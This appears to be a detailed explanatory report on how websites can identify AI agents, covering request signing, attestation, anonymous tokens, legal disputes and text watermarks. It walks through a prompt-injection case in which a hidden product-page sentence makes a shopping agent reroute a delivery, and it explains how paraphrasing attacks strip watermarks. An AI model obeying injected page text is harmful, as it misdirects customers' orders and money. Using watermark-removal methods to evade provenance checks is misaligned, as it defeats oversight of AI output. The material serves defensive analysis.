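Cloudflare checks these signatures for the websites it protects, and sorts the bots it recognises into verified bots and signed agents. In *The age of agents*, the company's August 2025 announcement, Lee explains that a verified bot, such as GPTBot, works for the company that runs it, while a signed agent generally takes its directions from an end user, such as someone who wants a cheap flight to New York. The platform it runs on signs its requests through Web Bot Auth, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy.

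The categories therefore depend on who directs the bot, not on what chooses its actions. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering, which rents out remote browsers, is a signed agent. Its URL Scanner, which uses those browsers to inspect web addresses, is a verified bot because one owner directs all its traffic. It also has a separate signature. A Browser Rendering customer could run a fixed Playwright script in a rented browser, and Cloudflare would sign those requests too. A site owner who reads "signed agent" as "AI agent" would misclassify the script.

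By May 2025 OpenAI was signing all requests from Operator, its browsing agent. Cloudflare's first signed agents, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block) and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In September 2026 Meunier and Major wrote that most web requests still carried no signature. Those requests include ones from people's browsers, so this does not show what share of bots sign.

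A vendor's claim to identify agents with "100%" certainty can be true only of agents that enrol. Suppose 100 AI agents visit a site and 30 of them sign their requests. The site can verify all 30, but its recall is 30% because the other 70 never signed. If 60 scripted crawlers also sign, only a third of the site's 90 valid signatures belong to AI agents, even if the vendor is right about every key.

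### What payment schemes add

A shop that receives an order from an agent usually needs to know whose money the agent is spending. Web Bot Auth does not provide this information, because Meunier and Major's draft excludes user authentication and any proof that the user delegated authority to the agent.

In the draft's example with two signatures, Alice's agent asks a remote browser service to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, then the service adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can verify that the service forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the service to act for it, let alone that Alice wanted the page.

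Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to supply some of the missing information. It uses the same kind of signed request and indicates whether the agent is browsing or about to pay. The agent can also send the merchant signed information about the payment and about the customer, such as whether they already have an account. The merchant can then connect the order to a known customer and a usable card.

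Several companies use the name "Know Your Agent" for a related check, modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. A provider establishes which person or company is behind an agent and issues the agent a signed credential, which the merchant can verify. This helps with a weakness of Web Bot Auth, which is that an unfamiliar domain may belong to anyone. However, the merchant has to trust the provider's checks, and because these take place before the purchase, they cannot show what the agent read on the way to the checkout.

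### A signed agent that obeys a product page

Suppose a customer tells the shopping agent to buy one kettle for less than €50 and have it delivered to their home. A seller on shop.example uses a hidden sentence in a product description to tell shopping assistants to send all orders to a collection point across town.

1. The agent requests the product page with a valid signature.
2. The shop returns the page, and the harness passes its text to the model.
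3. The model treats the seller's sentence as an instruction and chooses to change the delivery address.
4. The harness fills in the order form with the new address, signs the request and sends it.
5. The shop checks the signature, which is valid.

More careful signing would not have helped. Even if the agent signs the method, the page address and a hash of the form, the signature will still be valid when the delivery address is wrong. The model chooses the address before the harness signs, so the signature can only show that nobody altered the order afterwards.

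The page's encrypted connection does not help either. It correctly shows the agent that the page came from shop.example, but the shop served the seller's text as part of that page.

The usual response is to limit what the agent may do. The customer's payment credential might work only at shop.example, today, and for up to €50. If the seller's text gets the agent to add a €20 guarantee to a €45 kettle, the €65 payment will fail. The ambient-code project restricted its AI reviewer's permissions on the same principle.

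But the kettle with the wrong delivery address costs €45, which is within this limit. If the customer also restricts the address, the seller might try to make the agent buy a worse kettle at the same price. Each limit blocks one kind of misuse that someone foresaw, and may also block something the customer wanted, such as sending a present to a friend.

The customer could instead approve each order before payment. This would catch the changed address if the harness shows the form's actual contents and the customer reads the address. A summary written by the hijacked model might leave the address out.

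### A stolen key

A thief who copies the company's private key can sign requests as agent.example from any computer. These requests may differ from the real agent's in traits such as IP address or browser, so the shop is more likely to notice a stolen key than a prompt injection.

Meunier and Major state that the draft defines no way to revoke a key. The company can only remove the key from the directory and wait for websites to fetch the directory again, because the protocol gives it no way to warn them. The sample directory in the draft lets a site keep its copy for 24 hours. If shop.example fetched the directory at 08:55 and the company removed the stolen key at 09:00, the shop could keep accepting the thief's requests until 08:55 the next day.

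A shorter storage time would reduce the delay, but sites would have to fetch keys more often and would depend more on the directory being available. The draft tells sites not to discard stored keys just because a directory is unreachable, since otherwise one operator's outage would disable its bots everywhere. An attacker who could steal a key and knock the directory offline might therefore keep the key working for longer.

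The draft calls the lifetime of signatures the only faster remedy. A limited lifetime works against someone who has copied a signature, because the signature may expire within minutes. It does much less against someone who has stolen the private key, because the thief can sign each request with a new expiry time.

Short-lived keys better limit the damage from this kind of theft. The sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days, so a thief who copied it on the first day and stayed unnoticed could use it for a month. If the key were replaced daily, the thief would have at most a day, plus the time sites take to refresh their copies. However, an intruder who still has access to the company's systems can steal the replacement too. Operators also make mistakes under pressure, as Cline's developers did when they deleted the wrong token.

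Keeping the private key inside a security chip can prevent copying, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign requests.

### Whether agents must identify themselves

Signing is voluntary under Web Bot Auth, and the main American case on agent identification has not created a duty to identify an agent by any method. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had declined to use a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

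A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The appeals court's decision concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

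The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray adds that an agent whose own servers contact the website might be treated differently. Many remote-browser services work that way, so the ruling may protect them less than it protects Comet.

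The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint, and it alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The district judge cut back the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported on 1 December (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

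Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to identify. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, this requirement applied from 2 August 2026. Because the duty is to inform people, an agent that chats with a shop's employee would probably have to be identifiable as an AI, but one that only fills in an order form might not. The article does not require either agent to sign its requests.

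### Who decides which bots are legitimate

Web Bot Auth verifies an address but not its reputation, so someone still has to decide which addresses to allow. Any website can keep its own list. The protocol requires neither registration nor a prior agreement between bot and site, and Meunier and Major intend it to serve small operators as well as large ones. Many site owners will rely on a company such as Cloudflare. Bot operators apply to Cloudflare through a form, and Cloudflare decides whether to add the bot to one of its lists.

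Lee says customers asked for this service because they wanted easier ways to admit particular bots while blocking harmful ones. The company publishes its directory, with traffic figures for each bot, so that outsiders can see which bots it recognises. Site owners still decide which bots to admit. Without such a list, a small shop would have to research every unfamiliar domain, trust User-Agent names that anyone can copy, or block all automation.

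The objection is that a private company gains power over who can use much of the web. Cloudflare helped write the protocol, runs the list and sells a product, Browser Rendering, that competes with some of the applicants. It put Browser Rendering in the signed-agent group on the day it announced the group. A rejected applicant would have reason to ask whether Cloudflare had treated it fairly, though nothing in Lee's account suggests that the company has treated a competitor unfairly.

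Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one individual, because sites could use them to track that person. People who run an agent on their own computer could instead sign through a larger service, which would make them dependent on it, or leave their requests unsigned. The draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but it leaves the decision to each site. If enough large sites refused unsigned automation, bot operators would in practice have to sign.

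Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a site should be able to refuse an agent that its customer has chosen. Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant created security risks and had ignored repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they do not look at advertisements, and said it was defending people's right to use whatever AI they want. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The appeals court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

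The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees merit in both positions. Website owners need to be able to block hostile traffic, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. But owners will claim more control than they need, and people could break the terms of sites they use every day without knowing it.

Signatures would help a shop reliably recognise agents, whether it wanted to admit its customers' agents or exclude a competitor's. An operator that expects a site to block its agent therefore has little reason to sign, which is one reason the agents most in dispute may be missing from the signed traffic. Constantin reports that Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store in September 2026, so the dispute is no longer only about Perplexity.

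## Hardware attestation and proof of which software is running

A valid signature on a web request shows that the sender had a certain private key, but nothing about the program that used it. Remote attestation can supply some of this information. A chip in the sender's machine signs a record of the software running there, using a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. An operator can use this record to show what software makes up its agent, and a website can use it to check a visitor's device.

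### Measuring, signing and comparing

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9334. Suppose shop.example offers wholesale prices only to agents that run a program it has approved. When an agent asks for those prices, the check works like this:

1. The agent's machine has already measured its software while starting up. Code in read-only memory hashed the bootloader, the bootloader hashed the core of the operating system, and that core hashed the agent's program.
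2. The shop sends a new random nonce.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with the nonce.
4. A verifier, which may be the shop or a company it trusts, checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It also checks the nonce and compares the hashes with a list of known values.
5. The shop receives the verdict and decides whether to offer the wholesale prices.

Each layer hashes the next one before running it because a malicious program that measured itself could report the hash of a harmless one.

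The nonce stops the machine from resending an old answer, but it only shows that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements may be much older, and that the software can change immediately after the check.

The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, at the factory or later, can sign false measurements. A matching hash is informative only if someone has examined the program it belongs to and knows, for example, that it is an AI agent.

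### Running an agent in an enclave

An enclave is a protected part of a processor. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, should not be able to read or change what is inside it. The company at agent.example could load its harness, its model and the model's standing instructions into an enclave and have the chip sign hashes of all three.

If the company publishes the harness and the instructions, outsiders can compute the expected hashes themselves. The company can keep the model secret and let an auditor confirm the model's hash. Attestation is compatible with this secrecy. For example, Birkholz and colleagues list a use in which a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted model only after a customer's device has passed the attestation check.

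A fraudster might forward the shop's nonce to someone else's genuine enclave and pass the answer off as their own. To prevent this, the enclave can create a key pair internally and include the public key in the signed evidence. The shop then accepts only requests signed with the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave.

Many agents use a model on another company's servers. The enclave can then prove which harness is running and which address it contacts, but the model's provider would have to attest its own machines. If a large model runs on several processors, the evidence has to cover all of them.

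Attestation does not detect prompt injection. For example, a shopping agent may read a hidden sentence on a product page after the chip has measured its software. The agent still passes because its model, harness and original instructions are unchanged.

The operator may also keep the machine in its own building. Recent research shows that people with physical access to a server can break the protection of widely used enclaves and, in some cases, extract the keys that sign the evidence. The proof is therefore most reliable when a third party with no reason to help the operator cheat, such as a cloud company, keeps the hardware.

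### Checking a visitor's device

Websites can use attestation on visitors who are not trying to prove anything. In 2022 Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which let its devices skip CAPTCHAs. They build on Privacy Pass, a set of protocols in which a browser gets a token by passing a check and later presents it to a website. The check can vary, and *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) gives solving a CAPTCHA, having a valid account and running on trusted hardware as examples.

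*Private Access Tokens*, by Tatoris and Guerreiro, describes what happens when someone opens a site in Safari on an iPhone. The site asks the browser for a token, and Safari asks Apple to check the device. If the device passes, Apple contacts an issuer that the site trusts, such as Cloudflare. The issuer produces a token, Safari sends it to the site, and the visitor sees no CAPTCHA.

Apple learns about the device but not which site the person is visiting. The issuer learns nothing about the device except that it passed.

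Tatoris and Guerreiro, writing for Cloudflare, say that visitors can "prove they're human" this way, but the check is narrower. According to Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great*, a blog post based on Apple's presentation, Apple verifies that the hardware is genuine and that the user's iCloud account is in good standing, and it can limit the number of tokens to hinder bot farms. The post calls this a reasonable proxy for being a person. A bot farm would have to buy many devices, but an agent that works on one customer's own phone or laptop needs no extra hardware.

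Davidson and colleagues warn of a "hoarding attack", in which many devices collect tokens and pass them to a single client to spend. Limits on how many tokens each device can get slow this attack.

### How a blind signature hides the visitor

Private Access Tokens use a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token's number without seeing it, so the issuer cannot recognise the number when the visitor uses the token. Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* says that signing something unseen is fine here, though it would be a terrible idea for a mortgage.

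Apple uses a method based on RSA, a common signature scheme. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number m by computing m^d and keeping the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and again taking the remainder after division by N, which gives m.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the arithmetic also works with N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Each step keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

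1. The browser chooses the token number 5 and a random number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs what it received. It computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
3. The browser divides by its random number and gets 14.
4. The browser gives the site the token number 5 and the signature 14. The site computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

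The issuer computes (m × r^e)^d = m^d × r, where r is the browser's random number. The browser then divides by r, which leaves an ordinary signature on m.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the site sees 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they cannot match the two pairs. A browser with the token number 13 and the random number 4 would also have sent 7, because 13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33.

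Even with the signature, other details of a visit can help identify the visitor. Davidson and colleagues note that if a browser fetches a token when a site asks for one, few other visitors may have fetched one in the same few seconds. IP addresses can narrow the group further.

This helps explain why two accounts of the system disagree. Educated Guesswork says that one company could check the device, issue the token and run the website without being able to link the visitor's actions. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says that Private Access Tokens are private only if the party that checks the device and the issuer do not collude. Davidson and colleagues are closer to Mozilla's view. They consider checks that identify the user, such as an account login, unsuitable when one company plays every role, because that company could connect its records.

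### Web Environment Integrity

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a stricter check for the Chrome browser. Wiser (2023) announced it to Chrome's developers in *Intent to Prototype*. Websites could use it to request signed evidence about a visitor's browser, operating system and device. According to 9to5Google, the intended uses included detecting non-human traffic in advertising, bulk account creation and cheating in online games.

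Critics expected websites to use the evidence to exclude people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *WEI?* that some sites would block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to get started. Google's own employees had already acknowledged the second point in their explanation of the proposal. Mozilla makes a similar objection about control, since the attesting company would decide which devices qualified and each website would then decide which software to accept.

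Google's engineers proposed a safeguard called a holdback, in which Chrome would withhold the evidence on some visits even when the device could provide it. A site that blocked every visitor without evidence would then lose real customers. But a bot with no evidence could pretend to be a visitor whose evidence Chrome had withheld.

The idea also failed to satisfy the critics. *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), the minutes of a September meeting at W3C, the web's main standards body, records that Google's presenter, Philipp Pfeiffenberger, conceded that neither browser makers nor users had an incentive to keep the holdback. He said Google was no longer exploring the proposal for the web. On 2 November, Google (2023) confirmed that the Chrome team had dropped it and announced a trial of a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

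Pfeiffenberger still defended the aim. Without a better signal, sites identify bots by collecting detailed fingerprints of every visitor, usually without the visitor's knowledge. Martin Thomson of Mozilla doubted that sites would stop fingerprinting, and thought any additional signal would only improve their fingerprints.

HTTP Toolkit noted that Apple had shipped a very similar system a year earlier. Apple's tokens reveal less, since a site learns only that the device passed, but they also favour people who bought the right product. Educated Guesswork warns that if Android and Windows add equivalents, sites could give everyone else endless CAPTCHAs or refuse them altogether, and annoy only a small share of their visitors. The post adds that good privacy makes this more likely, because a private check is easier to defend as a requirement.

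Accepting several kinds of check would be fairer but weaker. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if an issuer gives tokens both to trusted devices and to anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, the token is only as strong as the easier check. Mozilla writes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

None of these checks tells a website whether an AI is choosing the visitor's actions.

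If a customer lets an agent operate Safari on their own Mac by reading the screen and moving the mouse, Apple has no grounds for refusing a token, because the hardware is genuine, the account is in good standing and the browser is unmodified. Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish agents running on the user's own machine by other traits, but a device check does not examine those traits.

Alternatively, an operator could attest a small program that sends each page to a server and carries out whatever command comes back. The program's hash would match the known value. Someone who read its code would learn that the decisions come from the server, but could not tell whether a model, a script or a person was making them.

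Hardware attestation produces a signed list of what the chip measured. To prove that a model is involved, an operator needs the list to include the model and a harness that carries out its choices. Attestation cannot prove that no model is involved, because the chip cannot measure everything that could influence the visitor's actions, such as servers elsewhere, a second computer plugged in as a keyboard, or advice that a person reads from their phone.

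A phone that ran only approved apps and forbade them to control one another would exclude the agent in Safari. It would also exclude many screen readers and other tools for disabled people, which need the same kind of control. When someone at the W3C meeting asked about assistive technology, Pfeiffenberger called it critical but regretted that it is also the first way people automate a browser. Even on such a phone, a camera could send the screen to a model and a small device could imitate finger taps without changing any measurement.

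A sealed script is a better counterexample. Suppose an operator runs the three-line flight-booking script and a standard browser in an enclave that can connect only to the booking site. The operator publishes the code, and the enclave signs every request with its own key. A verifier who has examined the code can be confident that no model chose any step during the run, even if a model wrote the script earlier.

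An operator can therefore prove that no AI model is involved by closing every outside source of decisions. A script can work under that condition, but a person cannot, because a person's decisions always come from outside the machine. A model with suitable equipment can also use any keyboard, mouse or touchscreen that a person can use, so device attestation could in principle prove to a website that a visitor is a pure script, but not that a visitor is an unaided person.

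Proof of presence shows that each action passed through the model, but not how much the model contributed. An attested agent may receive a task that spells out every click, so that the model only repeats what a person or script has already decided.

A missing token is not evidence of an AI either. The visitor may be using a Linux laptop, or Firefox on a Mac, which cannot use Apple's system according to Educated Guesswork. Davidson and colleagues write that a website may not be able to tell a browser that failed the check from one that ignored the request.

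### Proving that a person is behind the visit

A website could ask for proof that a person is behind a visit, rather than check the device. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person, for instance at an in-person appointment, and gives them a digital credential. The issuer gives each person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name, and uses a different pseudonym at each site so that the sites cannot combine their records.

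The credential shows that an issuer once checked a person, but not who is using the website now. If it is stored on a laptop, an agent running there may be able to present it, and the website would receive the same proof as if the owner had presented it. The owner could also rent it to a stranger. Adler and colleagues think a person could legitimately use a credential to vouch for an agent that acts for them.

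The issuer could require a face or fingerprint scan each time, which would make the credential harder to lend to strangers. But the owner could complete the scan and then let the agent take over. Even a scan before every click would not show whether the person or the agent chose the click.

The credential can limit the number of accounts. If a forum allows one account per credential, someone who wants separate accounts for a thousand agents needs credentials from a thousand people. This makes large-scale abuse harder, but any one of those people can still let an agent write their posts.

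Participants in the W3C meeting objected to using government identity documents in this way. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that some people have no such document or do not feel safe using one online. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla feared that an anti-fraud tool could become a requirement to hold a particular citizenship.

### Limiting the rate instead

Mozilla proposes a system called PACT that limits how much each visitor to a site can do, without trying to establish whether the visitor is a person. The reasoning is that bots do harm mainly by acting at a scale no person could, so limiting each visitor's activity is enough. The limit has to be tied to something that is costly to acquire in bulk. This can be a device, but a phone number or a paid subscription also works.

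For example, a VPN company could give each subscriber tokens. The subscriber's browser would exchange these at a shop for a credential containing a hidden counter. The shop can raise the counter after good behaviour and lower it after abuse. It learns only whether the visitor is still within the limit, not who they are or which company vouched for them.

Under this system, an agent could carry its user's credential. The user would remain accountable, and the shop would not have to allow the agent more activity than it allows the user. A company that runs agents could also vouch for them, and each site would decide whether to trust the company.

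PACT also has a weak-link problem. The shop cannot see which company vouched for a new visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, set low enough for the least reliable company on its list. Mozilla and others began sketching the design at a W3C workshop in May 2026, and it still needs a full privacy and security analysis.

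## Watermarks and embedded tags as marks of AI output

Unlike signatures and attestation, a text watermark does not depend on an operator who wants to identify its software, because the model's provider can add it. The provider's software builds a hidden pattern into the model's choice of words.

A watermark can therefore show that a model was involved, whoever runs the software. But it only works when the model has some choice of words. When an agent fills in the flight-booking form, the task dictates that it type "Oslo" and a particular date. Watermarks are more useful against software that writes reviews, chats with customers or opens pull requests.

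### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the method from which much later work starts. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would fit next. The watermarking software then does four things:

1. It hashes the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
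2. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random, as usual.

The detector repeats the first two steps for each token in a text and counts the green ones. It needs the hash function and the generator but not the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens at about the rate γ, so a surplus suggests a watermark. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the test is

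z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus over chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus that arises by luck. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A platform that tested a million human-written messages would wrongly flag about 30.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token review contains 130 green tokens. Chance would give 100, so the surplus is 30. Dividing this by √50, or about 7.1, gives z ≈ 4.2, and the detector reports a watermark.

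A 25-token chat message with 16 green tokens has nearly the same green share, but its surplus is only 3.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of 2.5 gives z = 1.4. About one in nine unmarked messages of this length would contain at least that many green tokens, so the detector cannot report a watermark. At a green share of 65%, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold, and most chat messages are much shorter.

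A platform could combine messages from one account. Ten messages like this one would contain 160 green tokens out of 250, which gives z ≈ 4.4. But scripted bots often post the same template repeatedly, and ten copies of one unmarked message with 16 green tokens would give the same score. For repetitive text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence of tokens only once. The ten copies then count as one message, and z falls back to 1.4.

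A stronger push towards green tokens makes short texts easier to detect. In one example, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, where chance would have given nine. But a stronger push also makes the model choose a word that fits less well more often.

### Predictable text

The first version of the green list banned red tokens. This caused errors in predictable text. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but the software might have put "Obama" on the red list. Adding a fixed amount to the scores of green tokens, instead of banning red ones, avoids this. If one token scores far above the others, the software picks it whichever list it is on, and the watermark has almost no effect.

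Predictable text carries little of the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small language model, OPT-1.3B, and their detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, often because the model had reproduced a memorised text. The detector caught all of the passages in the three-quarters of the sample where the model's choices were most varied.

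Computer code is mostly predictable, because a program fails if the wrong symbol appears. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, and that the watermark is more likely to appear in comments, where the wording can vary.

### The watermarks now in use

Until recently, few providers had a reason to mark text. In *Position*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that conflicting incentives among the parties had limited deployment. A provider that marks its text risks losing customers to one that does not, and someone has to decide who may use the detector.

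The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can recognise. According to the law firm Bristows, the requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the accompanying code of practice by the end of July. The code generally asks for several kinds of marking at once, and the law firm Slaughter and May says no single technique is enough to comply.

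Unlike the green list, which makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be, the deployed watermarks leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the random numbers used to choose between words. This family of methods goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It includes SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text.

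Aaronson's method, Gumbel-max, is the simplest of the family. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. A secret key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The software picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey", the values are about 0.31 and 0.77, so it picks "grey". Over many sentences, it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time.

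Someone with the key can recompute r for each word in a text. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but skew high in marked text. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) for all the words, which averages 1 per word in unmarked text. The word "grey" contributes 2.3.

With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. OpenAI's method, textGrain, avoids this by limiting the key's influence on each word choice to a fixed fraction of the model's uncertainty about the next word, and leaving the rest to ordinary chance. OpenAI announced the method on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text.

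Developers usually build AI agents on a provider's programming interface (API) rather than on its chat app, so the two companies' API policies affect whether agents' text is watermarked. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported Claude models mark their text worldwide, including text sent through the API. By December 2026, the supported models ranged from the newest back to Claude Opus 3. For several older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the developer changes a setting that controls how random the output is. OpenAI's rollout covered ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. API developers anywhere could turn the watermark on for some models, but their agents' text was unmarked by default.

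An ordinary website cannot test for either mark. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI first offered its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. A forum that suspects an account would have to ask someone with access for help.

Neither mark would reveal who runs the account. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of a bot that uses a commercial model to conduct romance scams. If one platform detects the mark and bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. The paper proposes watermarks that trace text to a particular user, even when several users combine their texts to avoid being traced. Such watermarks would help the police but would also make every customer's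 writing traceable.

### How much editing a watermark survives

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how many tokens an attacker would have to change to evade detection. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains only green tokens and the attacker, who knows the lists, replaces 200 of them. Each replacement can turn two tokens red, because each token's list depends on the token before it. That leaves 600 green tokens and z ≈ 6.3, still well above the threshold. In a long text, the attacker has to change about a quarter of the tokens. An attacker who does not know the lists has to change more.

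This calculation starts from a text in which every token was green, so it is close to a best case. OpenAI's test results are less favourable. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens and 95% of passages of 400. Replacing words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66% in one condition and to 17% in another. An operator could easily automate such replacements.

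Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that textGrain's extra randomness makes its mark harder to find after people edit the text. They consider a text of n tokens where only a share n^−p still carries the mark and the probability of the model's most likely token is below 1 by about n^−q. As texts get longer, a good enough detector can find textGrain if p + q < 1/2. It can find Gumbel-max if 2p + q < 1, a weaker condition whenever the text is at all predictable.

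For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the most likely token usually has a probability of 90%, q is 1/4. The detector then needs p below 1/4 for textGrain, so about 10% of the tokens must keep the watermark. For Gumbel-max, p can be as high as 3/8, so about 3% is enough. These percentages are rough because the theorem describes a trend and ignores constant factors.

The result applies when the number of "columns" in textGrain's random table, an internal setting, stays fixed. The weakness also comes from textGrain's particular design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed another method that leaves the model just as much free randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

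### Why no watermark survives every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without making the text much worse. The proof gives the attacker two abilities:

- The attacker can tell whether an edited text is still a good answer to the original prompt.
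- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve the quality, and enough such changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

A second, weaker language model can supply both. The attacker asks it to rewrite a random short passage of the marked text, keeps the new version if the quality has not dropped, and repeats this many times. The rewrites are like a random walk through all the good answers. After enough of them, the text depends very little on the original, so it is almost a random choice from the good answers and retains almost no trace of the secret key. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag many unmarked texts too.

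The attacker does not need to have the key or even know which method the provider used. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, including the green list, and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The proof doesn't establish how much work removal takes. Hundreds of small rewrites may be worthwhile for a fake news article but too slow for a chat where the other person expects an answer within seconds. The first assumption is also harder to meet for specialist text, since an attacker who knows no chemistry may not notice that a rewrite has spoiled a chemistry answer. Neither obstacle is large for small talk. An attacker with a good enough unmarked model could also skip the rewriting and have that model write the message.

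### Interactive watermarks for detecting bots

It is also hard to decide who should have access to an ordinary watermark's detector. Spammers could use a public detector to edit each message until it passes, but websites cannot check their visitors if only the provider has access. *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* (Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark that a person can set up during a conversation with a suspected bot. The method relies on the person's messages becoming part of the bot's prompt.

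Suppose a moderator on a dating site suspects that an account called Mara is run by an AI agent. With the main version of the scheme, the test would go roughly like this:

1. The model's provider has published a public key and kept the matching private key.
2. The moderator's software generates a new private key and computes the matching public key.
3. It hides this public key in the wording of an ordinary message about the weekend. Wherever two phrasings are equally natural, the choice between them can carry part of the key.
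4. If Mara is an AI agent, her harness passes the message to the model. The provider's software extracts the hidden key and combines it with the provider's private key, which produces a shared key.
5. The provider watermarks the reply using the shared key.
6. The moderator's software computes the same shared key from its own private key and the provider's public key, and tests the reply.

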